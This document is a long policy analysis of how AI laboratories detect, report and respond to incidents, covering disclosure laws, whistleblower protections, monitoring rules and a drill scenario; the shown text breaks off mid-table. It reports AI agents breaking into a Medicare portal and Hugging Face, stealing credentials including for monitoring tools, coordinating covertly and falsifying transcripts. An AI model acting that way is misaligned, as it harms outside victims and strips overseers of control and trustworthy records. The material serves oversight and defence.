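Security staff tend to assume, with some reason, that giving outsiders access makes leaks more likely. Anyone given confidential information can lose it, and evaluators are attractive targets because they may hold secrets from several laboratories. METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents at its own organisation. In March, thieves took a key to public models and ran up a large bill. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data through an access point that METR had left exposed by mistake. METR believes it lost nothing sensitive in either case, but it called both near misses and spent more on security.

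But observers also find faults that could otherwise cause a leak or an escape. The METR employee who attacked Anthropic's monitoring early in the year found weaknesses that a thief or a misbehaving model might have used. Anthropic's staff found the fourth break-in from the Irregular tests while preparing for METR's review.

The balance between the risk of leaks and the chance of catching faults might change with the number of evaluators. Suppose, using invented figures, that each evaluator independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of leaking something and a 1 in 5 chance of noticing a serious fault. The chance that all *n* of them miss the fault is then 0.8^*n*.

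| Evaluators | Chance of at least one leak | Chance that nobody notices the fault |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 80% |
| 6 | 0.6% | 26% |
| 20 | 2.0% | 1.2% |
| 100 | 9.5% | almost 0% |

The first six evaluators reduce the chance of missing the fault by 74 percentage points and add about half a point to the risk of a leak. Going from 20 to 100 adds 7.5 points to the risk of a leak and barely reduces the chance of missing the fault. Real evaluators are less independent than assumed here, because people who read the same logs tend to miss the same things, so six from two organisations would probably find more than six from one. An unnoticed fault in containment is also more serious than the nuisance of a leaked test score, because it may let a model attack a hospital.

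The claim is roughly true of large, loosely supervised groups, such as the thousands of contractors who could access Anthropic's models, but mostly false of a few evaluators who can't take the weights with them. The kind of access matters more than the number of people, since one partner with a copy of the weights can do more damage than 20 evaluators in a guarded room.

### The protected route for employees

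Employees see things that evaluators have not been invited to look at. California's SB 53, a law on the most advanced AI models that took effect in January 2026, gives a protected way to report to employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They may disclose information if they have reasonable cause to believe that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety through a catastrophic risk, or that the developer has violated SB 53.

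The employee can take this to California's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague in a covered job who has the authority to investigate or correct the problem. The developer may not punish the employee for reporting or use a confidentiality agreement to prevent it, although the agreement still applies to everything else. Large developers must also provide an internal channel for anonymous reports, send monthly updates to the person who reported, and tell their officers and directors, except any who are accused, about the reports at least every quarter.

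SB 53 doesn't protect employees who tell a newspaper, post documents online or send them to a friend at another laboratory, however dangerous the model. They may lose their jobs and be sued over confidential information. The protected route lets an official examine a secret without making it public, and California exempts these reports from its public records law. A federal trade-secrets law gives some further protection to people who confidentially disclose a trade secret to a government official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected violation.

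SB 53 sets a high threshold for danger. It defines a catastrophic risk, roughly, as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. An OpenAI responder who had believed on June 27 that the ExploitGym run should stop would have struggled to present agents scanning the company's own network as a danger on that scale. The responder might have had a stronger case in reporting that OpenAI was not following its published safety framework, if that was true, because SB 53 requires large developers to comply with their frameworks.

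The definition of a covered employee is also narrow. A product engineer who discovers a misbehaving model by accident may fall outside it and would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of suspected legal violations but not of dangers that are still legal. Contractors and outside evaluators have less protection, since SB 53 refers to employees. A METR resident who found something alarming at Anthropic would depend mostly on the terms METR had negotiated. Those terms should include an explicit right to tell the authorities about a serious danger without the laboratory's permission.

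## Who must be told, and how soon

On June 19, 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent broke into a data portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI first told the Australian government on September 10, 83 days later.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the delay from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister released in November at a senator's request. OpenAI was running the agent internally, without the usual safeguards on its public models, and had asked it to research medical spending. The agent tried and failed to get non-public data from another Australian health agency, then retrieved both public and non-public data from the Medicare portal.

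The damage appears to have been small. OpenAI told Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, that the model had read parts of the portal's internal files and settings and created a small test file. OpenAI had found no evidence that the model had opened patients' records, personal information or credentials, deleted anything, or kept a way to get back in.

| Period in 2026 | Days | Who knew |
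|---|---|---|
| June 19 to August 12 | 54 | Apparently nobody, until OpenAI reviewed billions of old test and training runs |
| August 12 to September 10 | 29 | OpenAI's security team, which had documented the breach by August 12 |
| September 10 to about September 19 | 9 | OpenAI and Services Australia, but not the prime minister's office |

A legal reporting deadline would have shortened only the middle period. OpenAI may have spent those four weeks checking other incidents from the same review, but it could have sent the victim a short warning before finishing those checks. In that time it finished and published its long technical report on the Hugging Face attack.

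The Australian government was mostly responsible for the last nine days of delay. OpenAI had emailed an address where Services Australia receives security tips from the public, and nobody there noticed the email for almost 36 hours. Staff confirmed the flaw on September 15. The national cyber security coordinator, Australia's AI Safety Institute and the prime minister's office heard nine days after the email arrived. OpenAI had used a normal channel for reporting a software flaw, but it probably should have telephoned as well, because its own agent had intruded into a government system.

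Anthony Albanese, the Australian prime minister, said OpenAI had taken "way too long" to disclose the Medicare breach (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*). *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"* (Hollingworth, 2026) reports that he described the breach in a speech at the United Nations and complained to Sam Altman about the late disclosure. It also reports that three other government systems might have been compromised. The government set up a taskforce and ordered a rapid review. It now has a stronger case for the AI safety law it hopes to introduce in 2027.

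### The intrusion OpenAI kept to itself

OpenAI had waited much longer to disclose an earlier intrusion. In early 2023 a hacker got into its internal messaging system and took details from employees' discussions about the design of its technology. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models. The public learned of the breach in July 2024, when the New York Times reported it.

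Executives told the staff at a company meeting in April 2023 and also informed the board. They did not tell the public because the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners. They did not tell the FBI or other police either, because they believed the hacker was a private individual with no known ties to a foreign government, and so did not consider the intrusion a threat to national security.

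The first reason is common, since many breach laws deal mainly with personal data. The second is weaker, because a company can't easily find out who a hacker works for. The police might have known something that OpenAI didn't, and they could have investigated confidentially.

### What the laws require

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the same SB 53 that protects some whistleblowers, also obliges companies to report. It covers frontier developers, meaning anyone who has trained or started training a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, including later fine-tuning. They must report four kinds of critical safety incident:

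- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or changes to or theft of them, that causes death or bodily injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk, with the same threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion that applies to whistleblowers
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury
- a model deceiving its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk, unless this happens in a test designed to produce such behaviour

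The report can be brief. It needs to give the date of the event, a plain description, why it qualifies, and whether it involved internal use of the model. The developer can send an amended version later.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act uses the same four categories. The governor signed the final version on March 27, 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The New York State Senate's *S. 8828* applies the act to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state.

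California gives a developer 15 days to report an incident after "discovering" it. New York allows 72 hours, and under the New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026) that period can begin as soon as the developer knows enough to reasonably believe an incident has occurred. A company therefore gains nothing in New York by delaying its formal conclusion, while in California it could argue for longer about when it discovered the incident.

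Both states require every frontier developer to report incidents, but the fines for not reporting apply only to large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. A smaller company that concealed an incident would break the law without risking this fine.

Illinois's SB 315 is similar to the other two state laws and also takes effect at the start of 2027, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). In *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), the law firm Morrison Foerster calls it the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. Auditors might find incidents that a company has missed or misclassified. A laboratory should check the Illinois reporting deadline separately, since those in California and New York already differ by 12 days.

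In the European Union, the AI Act covers general-purpose models with systemic risk, a category that normally includes any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Their providers must report serious incidents "without undue delay". A serious incident is one that leads, directly or indirectly, to any of these:

- death or serious harm to health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
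- a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The EU's voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed, defines "undue delay" in days. Signatories have two days to report a disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm. Each deadline runs from when the company becomes aware that its model was involved, and the company must report even if it only reasonably suspects that the model caused the harm. The breaches it must report include cyberattacks and the theft of weights, even by the model itself. Unlike the code, the American laws cover theft of weights only if it causes death or bodily injury.

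| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code |
| Imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours, to a suitable authority such as the police | 24 hours, to a suitable authority such as the police | No separate deadline |
| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
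| What the public sees | Yearly anonymous summary, from 2027 | Yearly anonymous summary, from 2028 | No routine publication of reports |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Reporting duty in force | January 2026 | January 1, 2027 | August 2025, with fines possible from August 2, 2026 |

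A company with €10 billion in yearly turnover could be fined up to €300 million in Europe, compared with up to $1 million for a single violation in California. But a late report under the code is not automatically a breach of the AI Act, because the code is only one way of showing compliance.

None of these reporting rules requires the developer to tell the victim. If the Medicare breach had qualified under SB 53, OpenAI would have had to report it to an emergency office in California by about August 27. That office may pass reports to state bodies and the US government, but SB 53 does not mention foreign governments, so the Australian government could still have been uninformed until September 10.

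### Which failures count

A model's escape is not automatically a critical safety incident in California or New York. The July attack on Hugging Face injured nobody and caused far less than $1 billion in damage, so it could qualify only on the grounds of deception. Some of the agents falsified transcripts, and the exception for tests probably wouldn't apply, because ExploitGym was designed to elicit hacking, not deception of OpenAI. The authorities would still have to show that the deception was aimed at OpenAI's controls or monitoring and revealed a materially greater risk of catastrophe. OpenAI could answer that its real logs remained intact and that the agents were mostly trying to satisfy a grader.

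The European code fits the July attack better, since it covers cyberattacks that injure nobody. However, the AI Act's obligations generally apply to models that a company has put on the European market. GPT-5.6 Sol was publicly available, but the unreleased research model carried out most of the attack. The code covers risk management throughout a model's development, which is a reason to report the attack, but nobody has yet tested this in court. A regulator that wants reports of escapes from laboratories should say explicitly that unreleased models count.

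Neither American law would usually require a report when a stranger uses a restricted model. The Discord group that ran Mythos Preview used a login and, as far as anyone has reported, never accessed the weights. Even if a court treated running a model as access to its weights, the states would require a report only if somebody had been hurt. In Europe, the duty to report would depend on whether the unauthorised use was a serious breach. Two weeks of harmless questions probably wasn't, but using the model to attack a hospital would be.

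SB 53's whistleblower chapter defines these incidents more broadly than its reporting rules do. It includes theft of model weights even if the theft causes only property damage. An employee may therefore be responsible for managing an incident that the company has no duty to report.

A press leak about an unreleased model does not by itself start any of these reporting deadlines. Anthropic did not have to report that Fortune had read its draft about Mythos. But California already forbids frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and New York will from January. If a newspaper obtained a true account of a model's dangers, the developer could therefore break the law by falsely denying it. Both states exempt statements made reasonably and in good faith.

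### An incident noticed on July 19

Suppose a company first notices an incident on July 19, 2026, and understands it on July 20, as OpenAI did when it connected the trouble in its own network with Hugging Face. Suppose also that the incident qualifies under every law, though the real one may not have. Each deadline then has two possible dates, depending on which day it is counted from.

| Rule | If the clock starts July 19 | If it starts July 20 | In force then? |
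|---|---|---|---|
| California, imminent danger | July 20 | July 21 | Yes |
| EU code, critical infrastructure | July 21 | July 22 | Yes, but no fines yet |
| New York, ordinary | July 22 | July 23 | No |
| EU code, serious cyber breach | July 24 | July 25 | Yes, but no fines yet |
| California, ordinary | August 3 | August 4 | Yes |

The Illinois law was not in force either. OpenAI announced its part in the attack on July 21, so the deadlines of three days or more would hardly have changed when people found out. A confidential report to California two weeks later would mainly have given officials a record to compare with the public statement.

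The legal argument about July 19 and July 20 changes the deadline by only one day, but an earlier start would have mattered much more. If the activity behind the June 27 alert had been a reportable incident, New York's 72-hour deadline would have fallen on June 30, eleven days before the attack on Hugging Face's own machines began. California's 15-day deadline would have fallen on July 12, when the attack was already under way.

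A report doesn't stop an attack, and an official might have read it and done nothing. But somebody at OpenAI would have had to write down plainly what the agents were doing, and a more senior person would probably have read it before it left the company. Even with shorter deadlines, the American laws would almost certainly not have required this report, because the June activity had hurt nobody.

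### California's suit against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026, accusing the company of misleading and endangering the public by testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. His office announced the suit in *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026).

Bonta relies on two older laws, one against unfair business practices and one against public nuisances. A public nuisance is, roughly, an unreasonable interference with a right shared by a community, such as a factory polluting a river. He wants a court to order changes at OpenAI, make it give up profits from the alleged violations, and impose civil penalties. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) puts the penalty at $2,500 for each proven violation by each of the two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC.

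The total penalty would therefore depend heavily on what the court counted as one violation. Counting 80 incidents once for each defendant would bring the total to $400,000, while counting a misleading statement once for each of a million customers would bring it to $2.5 billion per defendant. In either case, a court order on how OpenAI tests its models might affect the company more than the penalty would.

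The California Attorney General's Office alleges in its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua reports that OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. Some of the other 50 or so may have been brief or harmless, and the two sides may define loss of control differently. But the state also accuses OpenAI of answering its subpoenas with blog posts, other public material and redacted copies of a few dozen messages, so outsiders can't tell how serious the undisclosed incidents were.

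OpenAI replied that California's suit appeared to single it out over a challenge that every major AI laboratory had identified. Its spokesperson pointed to stronger safeguards and to the technical and independent reports that followed the attack (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

The central dispute is whether OpenAI should have expected the attack. The state calls it "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous, without their usual protections, in an environment with known weaknesses. OpenAI has described the episode as a rare and unexpected combination of events. The May message boards, the relay that agents built on Hugging Face's platform that month, and the June 27 alert are good evidence for the state. OpenAI can fairly answer that nobody predicted hundreds of agents working together against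 another company. But courts often ask only whether the general kind of harm was foreseeable, and it is not very surprising for agents to break into computers during a hacking test.

OpenAI's complaint about being singled out may even hurt it here, because if every major laboratory knew that agents might escape, OpenAI could hardly have been surprised. Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed their own cases only after July 21, which gives OpenAI some protection that a laboratory losing control of an agent in 2027 won't have.

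The state's account also has weak points. In its complaint, the state says OpenAI claims to have learned that it had lost control only after Hugging Face told it about the attack. But according to OpenAI's technical report, its own responders raised the alarm on July 19 and found Hugging Face's credentials the next day, before the two companies compared evidence. The state can still argue that this was much too late, but it will need to correct the order of events.

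A ruling for California could establish that a laboratory is legally responsible for an agent's foreseeable attacks even if no person intended them. That would partly fill the gap in criminal law that Schneier's readers noticed, where prosecutors may have to prove intent. But the state could win its claim about misleading statements without a clear ruling on foreseeability, because that claim depends largely on what OpenAI told the public. A trial court's decision would not bind other courts, and a settlement would leave the question open.

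### Telling people before the facts are clear

Early notices often contain mistakes. OpenAI's first statement, on July 21, probably got the agents' main motive wrong and called a research prototype a "pre-release model". Neither mistake seems to have done much harm, and both were easier to correct than the effects of several more weeks of silence would have been.

Incomplete notices were useful that summer. Hugging Face could not name its attacker when it announced the attack on July 16, but the announcement prompted OpenAI to call the next day. OpenAI's own disclosure then led Anthropic to search its records. This might have taken considerably longer if Hugging Face had waited until it could name the attacker.

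A first notice can be accurate if it claims only what the company knows. The company can report that one of its agents entered a system at a certain time, and that it does not yet know why or what else the agent did. Mistakes usually come from adding a motive or declaring that nothing else was affected. California and New York both let companies amend a report, which makes it easier to leave guesses out of the first one.

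Unpatched flaws are a better reason for delay, but they justify delaying only the public notice. When OpenAI wrote to Services Australia, the agency had not yet confirmed the weakness in the Medicare portal. An announcement that morning could have sent other hackers to look for it. The emails released in November show that government staff worried about OpenAI going public before they were ready. A private warning carried much less of this risk, and every day without one left the portal open to anybody else who found the same flaw.

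Companies can send confidential reports to regulators before a repair is finished, and California and New York exempt these reports from public records requests. But the yearly summaries will be anonymous, and companies have a reason to be cautious about volunteering more, since Bonta is using OpenAI's own admissions against it in his suit. A court could reduce this problem by treating a prompt report as evidence of care when it sets penalties, but the company should still have to fix what the report describes.

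## A response plan for when restricted access fails

OpenAI already had an incident plan when its agents attacked Hugging Face. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, released in late May 2026, describes procedures for grading, investigating and reporting AI safety incidents. A month after that release, OpenAI's on-call staff let the ExploitGym run continue. A plan is of little use unless a tired engineer can follow it at night without first working out who is in charge.

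The closest thing to a general standard is *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), published by NIST, the American standards agency. It replaced a 2012 version written when most organisations recovered from an incident within a day or two. Recovery now often takes weeks or months. The new version covers what an organisation should arrange but leaves out detailed procedures because they change too quickly. All its example incidents involve an attacker, so a laboratory has to adapt it to a model that breaks out by itself.

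In the table, "standard" means the NIST guidance, and "company practice" means what OpenAI says it does or is building. "Inference" means advice that comes from neither and is based on the incidents of 2026.

| Step | What the laboratory does | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Detect | Watches networks and models' reasoning, and takes reports from staff and outsiders | Standard, company practice |
| 2. Grade severity | Applies written triggers, and assumes the worse case while facts are missing | Standard for the triggers, inference for the assumption |
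| 3. Decide who may stop the work | Names the role in advance, and lets one person stop a run | Standard for naming the role, inference for the rest |
| 4. Halt the model | Cuts outbound access, then freezes the runs | Company practice for the pause, inference for the order |
| 5. Revoke credentials | Cancels logins, and the keys that can create new ones | Standard for accounts, inference for the keys |
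| 6. Preserve evidence | Copies records before cleaning anything | Standard |
| 7. Find every copy and every person exposed | Searches beyond the machines already known to be affected | Standard for machines, inference for model copies and people |
| 8. Notify those affected | Warns victims first, then authorities | Standard for the duty, inference for the order |
| 9. Speak to the press | Uses one spokesperson and confirmed facts | Standard for having a procedure, inference for the wording |
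| 10. Restore access | Checks each workload against written criteria | Standard, company practice |
| 11. Review and rehearse | Writes up the incident and practises the next one | Standard |

### The first move

The right first step depends on what has got out. NIST's guidance sorts incidents by type but has no category for an escaping model, so the table below is an inference.

| What has happened | First move | Likely mistake |
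|---|---|---|
| A model is acting outside its environment | Cut its outbound access, including through shared services | Leaving it running to see what it does |
| A stranger is using the model | End the sessions and cancel every credential that could reach it | Cancelling one login and missing another |
| Someone has copied a file | Find out what it contains and cancel any working credentials in it | Shutting down the model, which recovers nothing |
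| A newspaper has a true fact | Check whether the hole it came through is still open | Denying the fact |

Security teams sometimes let a human intruder continue in order to learn their methods. Nelson and colleagues accept this as an option but advise consulting lawyers first, because the intruder may break into something else in the meantime. There is even less reason to let a model continue, because the laboratory has the weights and can run the model again later in a sealed environment.

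If nobody knows which of the four failures has happened, the team should begin as if a model were escaping, because an escape can spread within hours, whereas a leak already in a newspaper changes little in a day. In July, the agents went from one Hugging Face worker to several clusters in under 13 hours.

### Detecting and grading

OpenAI's list of ways it may learn of an incident includes automated monitoring, staff, users, the press and regulators. Nelson and colleagues also want organisations to take outside reports seriously, such as a call from someone who claims that one of the organisation's machines is attacking him. Hugging Face would have made such a call if it had known whom to ring. A laboratory should therefore publish a telephone number that reaches the on-call team. Staff need an equally simple way to report incidents. In September, Fried and Sabin (2026) reported in *OpenAI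 discloses six new safety incidents* that OpenAI was introducing a new internal process for reporting safety issues.

NIST's definition of an incident includes any violation of an organisation's own security or acceptable-use policies, so agents' use of a software service as a message board would probably qualify before it had harmed anyone. The response team should then prioritise incidents using factors such as how critical the affected system is, how far the activity has progressed and how easily the organisation could recover, rather than simply handling them in the order they arrive.

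OpenAI is writing severity triggers of its own, which will set the response for each level. It names three kinds of behaviour they will cover:

- attempts to get round a boundary
- unauthorised coordination between agents or between separate runs
- getting round another organisation's security controls

The second trigger would have applied to the first message board in May. Until this year, a case like that could be filed as research. According to SiliconANGLE, OpenAI handled the Hugging Face breach through its normal incident process but treated its models' activity on a wiki as a further example of misalignment it had already described in research. In September, OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, a voluntary scheme for tracking, investigating and disclosing such cases, together with six reports.

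Having separate processes for security and research reports is risky, because somebody has to choose between them before anyone has investigated. It would be safer to send every report to one team, which grades it first and decides later whether to classify it as security or research.

### Who may stop the work

Nelson and colleagues recommend that an organisation's policy specify which roles may disconnect or shut down its systems. Senior leaders may keep the decision for critical services. In its August report, OpenAI listed the decisions that need an owner in a misalignment incident: pausing or ending the activity, isolating systems, imposing other containment measures, coordinating notices to those affected, and approving the restart. The report did not name the people who would make these decisions.

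A laboratory should let any on-call responder stop a test alone and protect that person from blame if the alarm turns out to be false. Restarting the test should take two people. Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief*, from an industry body of AI developers, recommends that at least two administrators cooperate on security-critical tasks. That rule works well for releasing weights or reopening a network, but an emergency stop should not depend on a second person who may be asleep.

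A rough calculation shows how little evidence a responder needs. Let *C* be the cost of pausing the test, *L* the loss if a real escape continues, and *p* the chance that the alert is real. If a pause would prevent the whole loss, stopping is the cheaper choice when:

*p* × *L* > *C*, or *p* > *C* / *L*

With invented values of $200,000 for *C* and $50 million for *L*, the responder should stop the test whenever *p* is above 0.4%. So an engineer who is 95% sure that an alert is harmless should still stop the test. Much of *L* would fall on other companies, so a laboratory that counts only its own losses will let too many tests continue.

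### OpenAI's 30-minute rules

OpenAI's post *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 18, 2026) describes small detectors that check a model's internal activity at every token it produces. They pass anything suspicious to larger automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and whatever reasoning they can read. The post also introduced two 30-minute limits. One is a goal of issuing an alert within 30 minutes of the system flagging a concern, which doesn't include any time before the monitor notices the problem.

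The most serious alerts, such as a likely violation of a critical security boundary, page the safety, security and research teams at any hour. The teams then have 30 minutes to show conclusively that the alert is false. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity, and they may also end the experiment.

This means responders would now need a reason to let a run continue, whereas in June they wanted a reason to stop it. On July 19, a pause half an hour after the first alert would have come more than two hours before agents stole the credentials to OpenAI's stored secrets. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls Model Security With Sandboxing, 30-Minute Alerts, and Training Pauses* reported that staff are "required" to pause. OpenAI's word is "expected", which leaves room for argument during an incident, so other laboratories should write "must" instead.

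The monitoring is required for reinforcement learning (training by reward) and evaluations that use tools, when the model is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. Since August 7, it has also covered every other use of Astra with tools.

OpenAI is also working on an automatic stop, which would end an evaluation if nobody answered a page within "a short period of time". In August, it did not say how long that would be. A second planned tool would let responders halt every run of a particular test, agent or type of workload across the company. NIST's guidance supports automatic containment, as long as people can also act manually. The automatic stop needs its own credentials, stored where research agents can't reach them, because in July agents stole credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool.

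### The price of false alarms

OpenAI estimates that monitoring takes about 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models. False alarms also disrupt work. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) warned customers that similar monitors in its products may slow or stop legitimate work, including defensive security and long-running tasks. In ChatGPT or OpenAI's coding tool, a user may be able to review a paused action. In software connected directly to the model, the task stops.

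The figures in this example are invented. A laboratory monitors 20,000 runs a day and has a real escape every three months. Each time staff are paged for a false alarm, 1,000 chips sit idle for an hour, at a cost of $3 per chip.

| False pages | Per day | For each real escape | Idle chips, per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 runs | 2 | about 180 | $6,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 runs | 20 | about 1,800 | $60,000 |

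A large laboratory could afford either bill, although a pause that ruins a week-long experiment would cost more than an hour of idle chips. The bigger problem is that people who have dismissed 1,800 alerts will probably dismiss the next one too. A laboratory with too many false pages should improve the monitor rather than lengthen the time limit, which would delay the response to a real escape without reducing the number of false pages.

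### Would it have worked in July?

OpenAI estimates that its current monitor would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is decent evidence that the agents' reasoning and actions contained warning signs that software can recognise, but weaker evidence that the monitor will catch the next attack.

OpenAI made the estimate with hindsight, and a monitor should do well on an attack its designers have studied. OpenAI also gave no false-alarm rate for the same weeks. A monitor that paged staff every hour would also have caught the attack, but staff would have ignored its alerts.

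OpenAI could make the estimate more convincing by testing the monitor on incidents its designers had not studied, counting the false pages, and letting an outside evaluator choose the cases. In September, it separately claimed that the safeguards then in its products would have prevented the attack. That may be true, but those safeguards were off during the test, and OpenAI will want to switch them off again.

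### Stopping without destroying the evidence

Nelson and colleagues want responders to keep incident data intact and keep a record of where it came from. Responders should also log their own actions and restrict who can read the log. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) includes an agent's prompts, reasoning and browser history among the useful records. An ordinary backup may contain none of these.

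Acting too quickly can destroy such records. Switching off a machine erases its working memory, where a running program may hold keys and unsaved messages. Reinstalling a machine overwrites its disk, and deleting an account may delete the only list of what an intruder took. The credentials that revealed the connection with Hugging Face in July were in files the agents had left in a publicly accessible outside account. OpenAI preserved those files before removing them.

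A sensible order is to cut the network, freeze the virtual machine, copy its memory and disk, and only then shut it down. If the team can't cut the network within minutes, it should stop the model anyway and accept the loss of evidence. The team should keep the copies in storage that neither the model nor anyone under suspicion can alter. Investigators should compare transcripts with network records, since some of the July agents tried to falsify their transcripts.

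Cancelling an intruder's credentials one at a time warns him to use the others, so it is better to spend a few minutes listing them and then cancel them all together. The list has to include signing keys as well as passwords. If he is copying files or attacking someone, waiting those few minutes would allow too much harm.

### Every copy, every person

Nelson and colleagues warn that a superficial search can leave an incident running on unchecked machines. It can also miss copies of a model, such as the checkpoint that OpenAI found late, on July 29.

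A laboratory can measure how well its search works by hiding harmless dummy checkpoints beforehand. Suppose it hides ten, and the search finds eight of them along with 40 real copies. This suggests that the search finds about 80% of what exists, so the best estimate of the real total is 40 / 0.8 = 50, with ten still missing. Ten dummies are too few for a precise estimate, since the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 44% to 97%, but the two missed dummies are reason enough not to declare the search complete.

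The list of people should distinguish those who know the model exists, those who have read its transcripts, those who could run it and those who may hold a copy. Only the last two groups' access needs urgent action. The rest mainly need to know what they may say and whom to call if a stranger contacts them. The list should also include AI agents with access to the logs.

### Telling victims, authorities and reporters

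NIST's guidance calls for written criteria on when to notify regulators and police, and for designated people to do it. The legal deadlines are the latest times allowed for notification, and the laboratory should normally tell the victim first, by telephone as well as email. The first call can be short, covering when the model or intruder got in, what it used, which records the laboratory is keeping, and whom to call back.

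The press procedure also has to be in place before an incident. The spokesperson should have a direct line to the incident lead, because a reporter's question may be the first warning of a security gap, as Fortune's was for Anthropic in March. Staff handling the incident should not brief reporters, and the spokesperson should not guess at technical facts.

### Reopening

Nelson and colleagues advise organisations to fix the root causes and check restored systems before using them again, and to monitor them afterwards. OpenAI did some of this in early July, but it restarted its cyber tests too soon.

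OpenAI was far more careful afterwards. It paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release and reviewed other research workloads one at a time, giving safety and alignment work priority for moving to the new environments. A large training run stayed on hold until August 28, and some smaller ones were still on hold in September. Lower-risk cyber tests were not automatically allowed to resume.

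A laboratory should write its criteria before the pressure to restart begins. These would be reasonable ones:

- Someone outside the research team has tried the old route and failed.
- The team has replaced every exposed credential and signing key.
- The search for copies has found all the dummies.
- A planted alert has reached a person, and that person has stopped a test run.
- Two named people have signed, and neither is responsible for the model's launch date.

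A test of the model's behaviour can support the decision but shouldn't settle it. OpenAI built traps from the hardest ExploitGym tasks to see whether a model would attack the surrounding systems. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, made an attempt in 56% of the tests, and Astra made none. This is a large improvement, but OpenAI's post doesn't give the number of tests. If a model makes no attempt in *n* independent tests, its true rate could still be as high as about 3 / *n*, at 95% confidence. After 300 clean tests that is 1%, or 12 agents in a group of 1,200. In July a single agent's post was enough to bring in hundreds of others.

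### Reviewing and rehearsing

NIST advises organisations to write an after-action report on each incident and to share lessons as they find them instead of waiting until the end. Under its May framework, OpenAI "may" hold a retrospective "if needed". A retrospective should be mandatory after any incident in which a model reached somebody else's system.

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* cites aviation as an example of how other industries learn from accidents. Aviation investigators sort causes into four levels, which fit the events of July well. The unsafe act was the agents' break-in, and the conditions that allowed it included a shared credential. The supervisory failure was the decision to let the June run continue. The top level was the company's choices, such as training a model for persistence and giving it access to the same service. A review that stopped at the unsafe act would have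 produced a software patch, which is roughly what happened on July 6.

The Frontier Model Forum recommends regular tests of response procedures, and Nelson and colleagues would include suppliers in them. A tabletop discussion can reveal basic gaps, such as nobody knowing who may call the contractor. A laboratory should also send a real page at three in the morning, without warning, and measure how long it takes to stop the run. Some drills should take place during a hacking test, when an attack looks like normal work.

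### An invented case: 72 hours

A laboratory is testing an unreleased model at a contractor's restricted site. At 9:00 on a Tuesday, a reporter calls to say she has four screenshots in which the model seems to be deleting its own logs. She plans to publish on Wednesday evening. Nobody at the laboratory knows whether the screenshots came from an employee, a contractor or the model.

The team contains the model first, even though it is the least likely source of the screenshots. Cutting it off won't bring the screenshots back if a person took them, but if the model sent them, it has outbound access and may be using it now.

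| Hours after the call | Action | Owner |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0:10 | Ask for the images and the deadline, promise to ring back by 11:00, and phone the incident lead | Press officer |
| 0:10 to 0:40 | Declare an incident, and move the discussion to phones or a system that no AI agent can read | Incident lead |
| 0:10 to 0:40 | Cut the test site's outbound access and freeze the model's runs | On-call security engineer, with the contractor |
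| 0:40 to 2 | Copy network logs, prompts, reasoning, viewing records and badge records | Evidence custodian |
| 2 | Ring the reporter with a first statement | Press officer |
| 2 to 12 | Match the images to a run, and replace every credential that could open it | Security team and contractor |
| 2 to 24 | Find out whether the model really deleted its logs | A safety researcher who did not run the test |
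| 12 to 24 | List copies and people exposed, and call the owner of any outside system the model touched | Incident lead |
| 24 to 36 | Decide which authorities to tell, and give the reporter confirmed facts before she publishes | Lawyer and press officer |
| 36 to 60 | Interview people who opened the run | A lawyer outside the security team |
| 60 to 72 | Decide what can reopen | Heads of safety and security, both signing |

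The press officer shouldn't ask for the source's name, but he can reasonably ask whether the reporter is sure her source is a person, since she may only have exchanged messages with an anonymous account. She may decline to answer.

His wording matters most in the first two hours, when he knows least.

| Avoid | Why | Safer wording |
|---|---|---|
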